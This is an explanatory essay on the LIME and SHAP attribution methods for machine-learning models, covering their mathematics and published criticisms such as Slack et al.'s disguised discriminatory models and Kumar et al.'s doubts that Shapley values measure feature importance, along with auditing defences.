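# SHAP and LIME: criticisms of their reliability and how practitioners respond

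## How LIME and SHAP explain a prediction

LIME and SHAP explain individual predictions of a machine-learning model. Both give each feature of a case, such as income or age, a number called an attribution, which represents how far that feature pushed the model's output up or down. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. The two methods have since become the standard tools of explainable AI, the field that tries to make complex models understandable to people. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21,343 papers had cited the original LIME paper by January 2025.

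Some models are inherently interpretable and do not need LIME or SHAP. If a lender's model adds up points for income and credit history, anyone can see the reasons for a score in the formula. Lenders, hospitals and insurers often prefer models that predict better but cannot be read this way, such as gradient-boosted ensembles, which sum the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. LIME and SHAP produce post hoc explanations for these models, using a separate procedure after training to calculate the attributions.

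Suppose a lender's model scores loan applicants from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a safer loan. The average score is 50. One applicant scores 90, and someone at the lender wants to know why.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one applicant

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method works on any model, since it only needs to supply inputs and record the outputs. "Local" means that LIME looks for almost linear behaviour among cases similar to the one being explained, which a model may show even if it is too complex to describe as a whole.

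It begins by making perturbed inputs, artificial applicants who each share some of the real applicant's features. The procedure describes the real applicant as a row of ones, one for each feature, and then switches a random selection of them to zero. A one means "keep her value" and a zero means "replace it". In tabular data, as Knab and colleagues describe the practice, the replacement is either a draw from some suitable distribution or a fixed reference value. So one perturbed input might combine her income and her years in her job with another person's debts. (In a text the ones and zeros mark words as present or absent, and in a photograph they mark patches of similar pixels as visible or greyed out.)

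The lender's model then scores every perturbed input. In one timing test, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 of them with a random forest of 1,000 trees, and the test took under three seconds on a laptop.

Next come the weights. An artificial applicant who differs from the real one in a single feature has more bearing on her case than one who differs in ten, so LIME gives each perturbed input $z$ a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the applicant $x$:

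$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls away, and hence how large a neighbourhood counts as local.

With the scores and weights in hand, LIME fits a simple model $g$ to the lender's model $f$. It picks the $g$ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g}{\arg\min}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

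Here $f(z)$ is the lender's score for a perturbed input, and $g(z')$ is the simple model's estimate of that score from $z'$, the row of ones and zeros. The formula squares the difference, so large errors count much more than small ones, and multiplies the result by the closeness weight, so errors near the applicant count more than errors far away. The first term therefore measures how poorly the simple model approximates the complex one near the applicant, and a low value means high local fidelity.

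The second term, $\Omega(g)$, penalizes complexity. Without it, the best imitation might use every one of several hundred features, too many for a person to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues restricted $g$ to linear models and capped the number of features at $K$ by setting the penalty to zero for models within that limit and to infinity for larger ones. Finding the best set of $K$ features directly takes too much computation, so they approximate it. They select the $K$ features with Lasso, a regression technique that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then set the coefficients with a least-squares fit.

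Those coefficients are the explanation. A positive coefficient for credit history means that, among cases like hers, keeping her own credit history raises the score, and its size indicates by how much. The user chooses the number of perturbed inputs, the width and the cap. LIME draws the perturbed inputs at random, so the output depends somewhat on the draw.

### The Shapley value: dividing a total

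SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains the applicant's score, which is 40 points above the average, by dividing those 40 points among her features. It uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for splitting the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants.

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Write $v(S)$ for the profit when the group $S$ turns up. An employee's marginal contribution to a group is the extra profit when she joins it. That amount usually depends on who is there already: a second electrician adds less than the first. Shapley's answer was to imagine the staff arriving one at a time, in every possible order, and to pay each person the average of what she adds on arrival. For player $i$ among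 a set $N$ of $d$ players this gives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the marginal contribution of $i$ to the group $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

The rule owes its standing to a proof that only the Shapley value meets four conditions. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) states three of them as axioms. Symmetry requires that two players who add the same amount to every group receive the same pay. The dummy axiom requires that a player who adds nothing to any group receive nothing. Additivity requires that when two games with the same players are combined, each player's pay equal the sum of her pay in the separate games. The fourth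 condition, which economists call efficiency, is that the payments sum to the total. Shapley's own list was shorter because his efficiency axiom also covered the dummy axiom. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives it in its entry *Shapley value*, his axiom requires that any group which by itself determines the outcome of the game share the whole proceeds. Adding an idle player to such a group leaves the amount to be shared unchanged, so the idle player must receive nothing.

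For the loan model, the players are features and the proceeds are points of score. Suppose the model has just two features, income and credit history. With neither known, the expected score is the average, 50. With the applicant's income alone it is 60, with her credit history alone 70, and with both it is the 90 she received. Two orders of arrival are possible:

| Order | Income adds | Credit history adds |
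|---|---|---|
| Income first | 60 − 50 = 10 | 90 − 60 = 30 |
| Credit history first | 90 − 70 = 20 | 70 − 50 = 20 |
| Average | 15 | 25 |

Income gets 15 points and credit history 25, which add up to the gap of 40. The table also shows that income alone is worth 10 points and history alone 20, so the other 10 points appear only when both are known. The Shapley value splits those 10 points equally between the two features.

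Lundberg and Lee restated the conditions for models as three properties. Local accuracy, which is the efficiency requirement, means that the base value plus all the attributions must equal the prediction. Missingness means that a feature absent from the case gets zero. Consistency means that if a feature contributes at least as much in a second model as in the first, whatever other features are present, its attribution in the second must not be lower. Using earlier results in game theory, they proved that among all methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores, only the Shapley value has all three properties.

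### What the score is when a feature is unknown

The example gave four numbers without explaining where they came from. Unlike a team with an absent employee, most models cannot run with an input missing, so "the score with income alone" has no meaning until a rule defines it. That rule is the value function, which gives $v(S)$ for every set $S$ of known features. The Shapley formula then uses these values to calculate each feature's contribution. Nearly all value functions fill in the missing features with substitute values and average the resulting scores, but they differ in where the substitutes come from.

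A conditional value function uses substitutes that are likely given what is known:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

If the applicant earns a high salary and her savings count as unknown, the method fills in the savings of people with high salaries. An interventional value function ignores the known features when it chooses substitutes for the others:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

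Here $\bar S$ stands for the unknown features. The high earner's savings are now drawn from applicants in general, which produces some combinations of income and savings that rarely occur in practice. The conditional form is also called "observational", and the interventional form is also called "marginal".

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a simple example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Two features always have the same value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is one half, so the difference to divide between the features is one half. With the interventional function, the first feature gets all of it, because changing the second never alters the output. With the conditional function, each feature gets a quarter, because knowing the second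 feature's value also reveals the first's.

Janzing and colleagues favoured the interventional form, which they based on the theory of causation developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In that theory, an intervention sets one variable and leaves the others alone. Here, the intervention changes only the model's input, such as the number entered for "income". This requires no assumption about how a person's debts or savings would change if her salary really rose.

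Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that interventional and conditional attributions coincide only when all the features are statistically independent, which is rare in data about people. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, proposed choosing between them according to purpose. They call interventional attributions "true to the model" because a feature the model never uses gets zero. Conditional attributions are "true to the data" and spread credit over features that carry the same information. Not everyone accepts this proposal, and Kumar and colleagues count the choice among their reasons to doubt that Shapley values measure importance at all.

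The substitutes come from background data, a set of reference cases often sampled from the training data. To compute an interventional $v(S)$, the software keeps the applicant's values for the features in $S$, copies the rest from each reference case in turn, and averages the model's scores. When $S$ is empty, the result is the average score of the reference cases, so the background data also set the baseline for every attribution.

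A linear model shows how much the choice of background can change an attribution. In such a model, a feature's interventional attribution is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the background average. Suppose each extra 1,000 dollars of income adds half a point to the score, and an applicant earns 60,000. Her income contributes 10 points if the background is all applicants, who average 40,000, but only 2.5 if it is approved applicants, who average 55,000. Both figures are correct, but the first helps explain why her score differs from that of applicants in general, and the second why it differs from that of approved applicants. Some versions use a single reference case as the background. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), for instance, the attributions behind reasons for a credit refusal take their substitute values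 from a "passing reference".

Conditional value functions are harder to compute because few applicants, perhaps none, share this applicant's exact income, which leaves little data to average over. Practitioners usually pool similar cases, assume the data follow a convenient distribution such as the normal, or train another model to predict the missing values or the expected score. Chen, Covert and colleagues point out that the error in these estimates is itself hard to measure, because the true conditional averages are known only for artificial data. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional function but, to make it easier to calculate, approximated it by treating the features as independent, which gives the interventional function.

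### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Even once the value function is chosen, the formula takes a lot of computation because it runs over every subset of features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP are two methods that avoid going through every subset.

KernelSHAP, from the 2017 paper, works on any model and looks a good deal like LIME. It switches features on and off at random, scores the results, and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients are the attributions. Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular choice of weights makes the coefficients equal to the Shapley values. For a perturbed input that keeps $s$ of $M$ features, the weight is

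$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

and there is no complexity penalty. LIME's weights fall steadily as more features change. These are symmetrical, and heaviest at the two ends: with ten features, an input that keeps one feature or nine weighs 70 times as much as an input that keeps five. When $s$ is 0 or $M$ the weight becomes infinite, which forces the regression to reproduce the base value and the prediction exactly.

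Suppose that, for the four scores in the loan example, LIME gives the real applicant a weight of 1, each case with one feature replaced a weight of 1/2, and the case with both replaced a weight of 1/4. The best-fitting line then has coefficients of about 16.7 for income and 26.7 for credit history, and gives the applicant a score of 88.9 instead of the model's 90. With the KernelSHAP weights, the line must match the model's scores of 50 for the case with both features replaced and 90 for the applicant, so the coefficients have to sum to 40. The other two cases imply income coefficients of 10 and 20. Because they have equal weight, the best fit is the average, 15, which leaves 25 for credit history.

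For a model with many features, KernelSHAP tries only a sample of the subsets, so its attributions are estimates that vary from run to run, though they vary less as the sample grows. TreeSHAP avoids sampling by relying on the limited number of leaves, or end points, in a decision tree. Instead of running the tree once for each subset of features, the algorithm that Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) describe in *Explainable AI for Trees* goes down the tree once and tracks what proportion of all subsets would reach each leaf. Its running time grows with the number of leaves and the square of the tree's depth, while the direct method's running time doubles with every added feature. Because SHAP attributions are additive, the attributions for an ensemble are the sums of the attributions for its trees.

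The gain in speed is large. On a chronic kidney disease dataset with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time to produce basic explanations of comparable precision, and over three years to produce explanations that also cover pairs of features.

TreeSHAP comes in two forms, which use different value functions. The interventional form takes a set of background data and computes the interventional attributions exactly. The path-dependent form uses counts stored in the tree during training, so it needs no separate background data. Where the tree splits on an unknown feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. If 70 per cent of training applicants fell below an income threshold and scored 40, and the other 30 per cent scored 80, an applicant of unknown income is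 given 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 80 = 52. As Chen, Covert and colleagues note, this only roughly approximates the conditional value function, so the algorithm solves the Shapley formula exactly for an inexact $v(S)$. The current documentation of the SHAP software library lists both forms as settings, along with an "auto" option, and describes background data as optional. Two analysts can therefore report "SHAP values from TreeSHAP" for the same model and have computed different quantities.

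### What the inventors promised

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that LIME could explain the predictions of any classifier "in a faithful way". They wanted to help people decide whether to trust a single prediction before acting on it and a whole model before using it. To help with judging a whole model, they added a procedure that selects a small, varied set of cases for a person to inspect. They tested faithfulness by training simple models that used at most ten features for any case, so that the important features were known, and LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of them. They also described the method as fairly robust to sampling noise. They acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, but thought the user could at least measure the fit and report it.

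Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores, and concluded from their theorem that any such method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. This applied to LIME, whose weights were chosen by rule of thumb. They also claimed that SHAP values agree better with human judgement, and tested this by asking people recruited online to divide credit in simple stories. In one, three men score 5, 4 and 0 and jointly win 5 dollars because the prize equals their highest score. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0 dollars. Lundberg and Lee found that people's answers agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with the rival methods. The samples were small (30 people for one story, 52 for the other), and the stories had two or three players, whereas a credit-scoring model may have hundreds of features.

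### Four uses for the scores

Ribeiro and colleagues showed how LIME can help debug a model. They deliberately trained a bad image classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf but no husky had snow in the background, so it learned to detect snow. Of 27 graduate students who looked at ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. In a more realistic case, a text classifier sorted postings about Christianity from postings about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. Its accuracy on separately collected web pages was 57.3 per cent. Lundberg and colleagues later used TreeSHAP on a model already in use in a hospital to find which features were making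 its predictions worse over time.

Auditors worry instead that a model may discriminate by sex or race, perhaps through a stand-in such as postcode. The choice of value function greatly affects whether SHAP reveals this. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths among 25,535 people in a US health survey and left body mass index out of it. Interventional attributions gave body mass index zero, while conditional attributions gave it a substantial share because it correlates with waist measurement and other features the model did use. Conditional attributions therefore offer a way to detect a model's hidden reliance on a protected characteristic that was left out in the same way. The "Equal Treatment Inspector" in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) is an audit tool built on SHAP values, and its evaluation compares results under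 both value functions.

US law entitles rejected applicants for consumer credit to reasons for the decision. Chen, Janizek and colleagues tested whether interventional or conditional attributions would serve these applicants better. They trained a model on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and reset up to ten of them, in order, to the average value. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional rankings. This follows from the definitions, since conditional attributions can direct an applicant to a feature the model does not use. The test measures what changes the model's output, which is not quite the same as what an applicant could change.

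Scientists use attributions to learn about the world, and treat the model mainly as a summary of the data. For this purpose, conditional attributions did better than interventional ones in a simulation by Chen, Janizek and colleagues. They took measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40. They then fitted a model and ranked the genes by average attribution. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 because the fitting method tends to keep one gene from a group that rise and fall together and drop the others, and the dropped gene is sometimes the one that matters.

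## Slack et al. (2020): a discriminatory model with an innocuous explanation

LIME and SHAP rely on perturbed inputs, many of which describe people who could not exist. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on three features, the third of which is always the product of the first two. In a lender's records, these might be an applicant's number of loans, average loan size and total debt, with both amounts in thousands of dollars. An applicant with the values 2, 3 and 6 owes $6,000 on two loans. If SHAP treats only the total as unknown, it may replace the 6 with another applicant's 20. The model must then score someone who owes $20,000 on two loans that average $3,000.

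The training data contained no such person, so nothing in training determined what the model should output for her. The model still outputs a score, and SHAP averages it in with the rest. Impossible cases can also make up most of the sample. Three features can be kept or replaced in eight ways, and only two are sure to satisfy the rule: keeping all of the applicant's values, or taking all three from the same reference case.

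### What Slack and colleagues found

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, presented at a conference in February 2020, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that a dishonest company could exploit this weakness. They imagined a company that wants to use a discriminatory model for bail, parole or credit decisions, and regulators who examine the model with LIME or SHAP before approving it. The researchers built models that discriminated by race or sex on real cases, yet both methods usually ranked a harmless feature first.

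Slack et al. used three public datasets. COMPAS, named after a risk score that some US courts use, covers 6,172 criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida, of whom 51.4 per cent are African-American. Communities and Crime describes 1,994 US communities, and its sensitive feature is the share of residents who are white. German Credit contains 1,000 loan applicants, 69 per cent of them men.

For each dataset, Slack and colleagues began with an openly discriminatory model that used only the sensitive feature. The COMPAS model, for example, labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. They then made disguised versions and explained those versions' decisions on the held-out tenth of the cases. In German Credit, the harmless feature was the loan rate as a percentage of income. In the other two datasets, it was an invented feature with no connection to race.

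| Dataset | LIME: harmless feature displaced the sensitive one | SHAP: sensitive feature lost first place | SHAP test: disguised model agreed with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

For one COMPAS defendant, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 under the original model and zero under the disguised one. The invented feature's coefficient rose from zero to 0.42.

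SHAP was somewhat harder to fool than LIME. When the disguise relied on two harmless features instead of one, race dropped out of first place in only 67 per cent of COMPAS cases and 71 per cent of Communities and Crime cases. Slack and colleagues put this down to local accuracy, the requirement that SHAP's attributions add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread credit over several features. They claim in the introduction that the explanations did not flag the sensitive feature as important for any test case, but their SHAP results don't support that. SHAP still ranked sex first for about 15 of the 100 applicants in the German Credit test set, which a regulator who read every explanation would have noticed.

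In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated Slack et al.'s COMPAS experiment, largely with the original code, and got nearly identical results.

### How far the result reaches

The deception requires someone who controls the model and wants to mislead. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, where everyone wants the same thing from an explanation, from adversarial ones, where its provider and recipient have opposing interests. A data scientist debugging her own model has no reason to disguise it, but a bank that must justify a refusal to a customer who suspects discrimination might. Control of the model isn't always necessary, however. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) shows that the choice of background data can mislead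 an auditor even when the model stays the same.

The models disguised against LIME made the same decisions as the originals on every held-out case, but those disguised against SHAP made different decisions on 9 to 25 per cent of cases (last column of the table). Where a disguised model departed from a purely racial rule, it was not following race, so an explanation that ranked another feature first may have been correct. Disguising a model against SHAP may not always change this many decisions, though. When Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) rebuilt the one-feature SHAP disguises in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, the disguised models agreed with the originals on 93 per cent of cases in COMPAS, 97 per cent in Communities and Crime and 83 per cent in German Credit.

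A company would also need some idea of which method the regulator will use. Slack and colleagues found that models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, while those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. A regulator who runs both methods without notice is therefore harder to deceive. Changing the settings of a single method helps much less. On COMPAS, the deception worked equally well across a wide range of LIME's neighbourhood widths, and with 5 or 15 background cases for SHAP instead of the expected 10.

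The experiment shows how wrong an explanation can be when someone has arranged for it to be wrong, but not how often this happens by accident. There is some cause for concern, because a model not designed to deceive must also score impossible cases. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) point out in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* that a model could be perfectly accurate on all realistic inputs and still get misleading attributions because of its outputs elsewhere. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on the same diabetes data, with no attempt at disguise. The two models agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, yet SHAP explained them differently even for a patient on whom they agreed. Both explanations may be right, because two models can reach the same prediction in different ways. But a regulator can't infer from a model's good predictions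 that its outputs on artificial cases are sensible.

### Defences

One remedy is to make the artificial cases more realistic, so that a model can hardly treat them differently from real ones. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, give the example of a large house whose price SHAP treats as unknown. Ordinary SHAP may fill in the price of a small house, whereas a data generator (a model that has learned which values go together) would fill in a price that suits a large one.

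Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tried three such generators and let the simulated deceiver use them as well. Two of the three made LIME considerably harder to fool on COMPAS and German Credit. Neither helped much on Communities and Crime, where many features depend strongly on one another. For example, the percentages of white, Asian and other residents must add up to 100. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that the generators failed to capture such strict rules. SHAP improved less than LIME.

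The improvement in LIME also considerably changed its explanations of ordinary, undisguised models, whereas SHAP's barely changed. The defence also depends on a good generator, which has to learn from the company's training data. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja therefore want the law to give inspectors access to that data. They add that the defence does not have to work every time, because a few undisguised cases would be enough to alert inspectors.

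Taufiq and colleagues keep SHAP's usual substitutes but discard the unrealistic results. Their value function averages the model's output only over cases that fall within a region $\mathcal{Z}$ of plausible inputs:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\ X\in\mathcal{Z}\big]$$

The term $do(X_S=x_S)$ means that the method sets the known features to the applicant's values, as an interventional value function does. In the two-loan example, the method would exclude a replacement total of 20 and keep only totals close to 6. The model's outputs outside $\mathcal{Z}$ no longer affect the attributions. Someone must still decide which cases are plausible, usually by training another model to estimate plausibility, and mistakes in that step would let impossible cases back in.

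Conditional value functions also resist this kind of manipulation, since they depend only on the model's behaviour on realistic data. However, Taufiq and colleagues object that these functions can assign importance to a feature the model never uses.

Carmichael and Scheirer look for inconsistent behaviour instead. The auditor gathers her own real cases, records the model's decisions on them, and checks whether its decision on each artificial case fits its decisions on the most similar real ones. An undisguised model should be about as consistent on artificial cases as on real ones, while a disguised model should be noticeably less consistent on the artificial cases. The method measures this difference, and the auditor flags the model if the difference exceeds a threshold.

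With a well-chosen threshold, this check caught every disguised model on the same three datasets and flagged no honest one. For SHAP, any threshold from 0 to 0.12 worked. For LIME, it had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, because one honest model scored 0.11 and the lowest score among the disguised models was 0.12. An auditor with an unfamiliar dataset couldn't know in advance where to set so precise a threshold. Carmichael and Scheirer also used the check to discard suspicious artificial cases before computing an explanation, and on COMPAS this returned race to the top features. The check needs real data that the auditor has collected independently, but not much of it. On COMPAS, it worked almost as well with a tenth of the available cases.

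SHLIME, a simpler proposal from Chauhan and colleagues, multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score to take advantage of the different ways the two methods fail. LIME withstands crude attacks but fails abruptly against good ones, while SHAP starts to fail earlier but more gradually. In their COMPAS tests, the combined score started to fail at about the same point as LIME and then declined as gradually as SHAP.

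However, Chauhan and colleagues tested SHLIME only against disguises aimed at LIME or SHAP separately. They acknowledge that a fair comparison would need a disguise aimed at the combination, and that they did not check how well SHLIME explains ordinary models. It may explain them poorly, because it multiplies the two methods' scores. The paper describes SHAP values as lying between 0 and 1, but attributions can be negative, and a feature that scores −0.4 under both methods would come out at +0.16. The products also lose local accuracy, the property that gives SHAP's numbers their meaning.

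Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) report a more promising result in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. Their method, AXE, grades explanations rather than producing them, and uses only real cases. Suppose an explanation ranks sex as the most important feature in a model's decision on a woman's loan application. AXE finds the real applicants closest to her on that feature alone and uses the model's decisions on them to predict its decision on her. If the model really decides by sex, the prediction will nearly always be right.

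Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten disguised models across the three datasets, and the explanation that named the sensitive feature scored higher than the harmless alternatives every time. For the German Credit model disguised against LIME, it scored 1.00 and the harmless one 0.68. Two rival measures, which are based on how the output changes when features are altered, picked the wrong explanation for three and seven of the ten models respectively, because the same disguise works against them too. Each model's decisions depended on a single feature, which makes the right answer unusually clear. AXE also gives credit to any feature that predicts the decisions, so a close proxy for race could score as well as race itself, whether or not the model uses the proxy.

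None of these defences is guaranteed to work. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) says that designing audits that withstand advanced manipulation is an open problem, and *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) concludes from earlier work that nobody can completely rule out such deception.

### What an auditor can test instead

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner can't check whether a company's explanations have anything to do with its model unless she can submit cases to the model and see its decisions. With that access, she can test for discrimination directly, so they advise her to ignore the company's explanations.

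The simplest test for discrimination compares outcomes by group on real data. Slack and colleagues' original models would have failed it because they had a demographic parity ratio of zero, meaning that one group never received the outcome that the other did. The disguises could not have concealed this disparity. The German Credit model labelled men good customers and women bad ones, and its SHAP disguise changed 20 per cent of the decisions. Even if every change had favoured a woman, about 65 per cent of women would have been labelled good customers, compared with all the men. On COMPAS, the same calculation leaves a gap of about 80 percentage points between African-American defendants and everyone else.

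The figures depend on which cases the auditor examines. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) warns that a company can supply a hand-picked sample that looks fair but still resembles the full data, so the auditor should choose the cases herself. It also cites evidence that systems can behave differently in use than under audit, which is a reason to also examine past decisions on real customers.

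An examiner cannot tell from a gap in outcomes alone what caused it. Men might pass more often because the model uses sex, or because they have higher incomes in that dataset. Bordt and colleagues suggest further measures such as equal opportunity, which in lending would compare approval rates only among people who would repay. The examiner could also submit the same application twice with only the sex changed, but the altered application is a perturbed input, and a disguised model might give a misleading output for it. If she can read the source code, she may find the disguise. Bordt and colleagues caution that such work takes considerable staff and money, and that researchers do not yet know how many of the law's requirements an outsider can check.

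Explanations are still useful in an audit, but a low attribution for race or sex cannot clear a model when the company being audited controls the model. Even if the company is honest, the model may still rely on a proxy such as postcode. A high attribution is more informative, because a company has no motive to fake one, and it gives the auditor something specific to test. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, ask anyone who claims that explanations promote fairness to specify the method, the kind of fairness, how the method promotes it, and who benefits. Slack (2022) concluded in a talk that post hoc explanations can help people decide whether to trust a model, despite their shortcomings.

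## Kumar et al. (2020): why Shapley values may not measure importance

Even a company with nothing to hide can mislead people with SHAP if the numbers do not mean what readers expect. Kumar and colleagues accept that the Shapley value is a sound way to divide a payoff among players, but they deny that it measures importance when the players are features and the payoff is a model's output. Some of their objections are mathematical, and others concern what people want from an explanation.

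"Important" could mean several things. A feature might matter because the model's formula uses it, because knowing it helps to predict the output, because it affects other features that the model uses, or because changing it would bring a better result. A number that correctly measures importance in one sense can be wrong for another. Several of the objections weaken once the analyst picks a meaning, but those about interactions between features and about advice do not.

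### Unused features and unrealistic cases

Kumar and colleagues call the choice of value function a catch-22. Conditional functions can credit a feature the model never uses, while interventional ones depend on the model's output for unrealistic cases, the weakness that Slack and colleagues exploited.

Giving credit to an unused feature can help reveal a proxy, but calculating that credit requires extra modelling. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ sets of known features, and each needs its own estimate of how the unknown ones vary, so the explanation depends on a second model of the data. Path-dependent TreeSHAP avoids this work, but its stored counts contain no information about features outside the model, so it cannot reveal indirect reliance on a protected attribute that the lender left out.

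Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show a problem with estimating conditional expectations without a second model. The simplest estimate averages the output over training cases that exactly match the known features. If no one else shares any of a patient's exact feature values, such as her blood pressure, then any one feature singles her out, and the "average" is her own prediction. The first feature added therefore gets all the credit. Each feature comes first in equally many orderings, so all the features get the same attribution, whatever the model does with them.

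Averaging over patients with similar values avoids this, but the attributions then change with the definition of "similar". Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional attributions for the other seven were also nonzero. The estimates remain hard to check. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), two current software packages provide no confidence intervals with established guarantees for their conditional importance scores.

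Janzing and colleagues see no dilemma, since they want to explain only the model's computation. They think it is a mistake to try to "improve" SHAP with better conditional estimates. As support, they fitted linear models to smartphone motion data and took the true attribution to be a feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Over 1,000 runs, they judged interventional attributions more accurate than conditional ones. But that benchmark is the formula for an interventional attribution in a linear model, so the test was almost certain to favor interventional attributions.

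Chen, Janizek and colleagues replied to Kumar et al. by proposing that people choose the value function to suit their purpose. They also found that scientists may not need the conditional value function. In their simulated drug study, they replaced the original model with Elastic Net, a type of regression that spreads weight over correlated features. Interventional attributions then recovered more of the true genes than they had with the original model, and did about as well as conditional attributions of that model. Fitting the new model took seconds, while the conditional calculation had taken six hours on a laptop.

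This reply answers half of the dilemma. If we want to know what a feature reveals about the output, it is not an error to credit a feature that the model doesn't use. For example, body mass index helps to predict the output of a model that uses waist size instead. But the interventional form's artificial cases are still unrealistic, even when we have a reason to choose that form.

### A copied feature changes the result

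Even with perfect conditional estimates, the attributions depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose that features A and B add nothing to a prediction alone but add 12 points together. A model that multiplies two independent features, each with an average of zero, behaves this way. Each feature adds nothing when it comes first and 12 points when it comes second, so each gets the average, 6 points.

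If we now add C, an exact copy of B, knowing C is as good as knowing B. A is therefore worth 12 points together with either or both of them, while B and C without A are worth nothing. A adds 12 points when it comes second or third, which happens in four of the six orders, so it gets 8. B adds 12 only when A comes before it and C after it, which happens in one of the six orders, so it gets 2, as does C. B's attribution has fallen from 6 points to 2, and B and C together get only 4, although the scores of real applicants are the same as before.

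The shift comes from the interaction between A and B. If each feature had simply added its own points, B and C would have split B's old share equally and A's share would have stayed the same.

Kumar and colleagues point out what this could do to a fairness audit. Suppose B is an applicant's sex and C is a job code that always matches sex in the lender's data. A model that uses sex and a model that uses the job code will then make the same decision on every real applicant, yet an auditor could obtain any of these results:

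| Method | A | Sex (B) | Job code (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, job code not listed | 6 | 6 | – |
| Conditional, job code listed | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Interventional, model uses sex | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Interventional, model uses job code | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The attribution for sex is 6, 2 or 0, depending on the method, the list of features and which of two interchangeable columns the model uses. More copies would dilute it further. With five identical features in place of B, each would get 0.4 points and A would get 10. An auditor can prevent this dilution by treating sex and its copies as a single player, which restores the even split of 6 and 6, but she must first know which features are proxies. Most real proxies are also imperfect, so she would have to decide how closely a feature must match sex to be grouped with it.

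Chen, Janizek and colleagues found the same effect in real data. Their mortality model did not use body mass index, but when they added it to the list of features, the conditional attributions of the other features became relatively smaller.

Interventional attributions can also miss a proxy in practice. *FairLint-DL* (2026), which describes a tool for testing neural networks for bias, reports a test on census data in which race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010. Yet the ratio between racial groups' rates of favourable predictions was 0.564, where 1 would mean equal rates. The paper suggests that race acted through correlated features. The gap shows that a low SHAP score for race is no evidence of equal outcomes, though it doesn't prove the paper's explanation.

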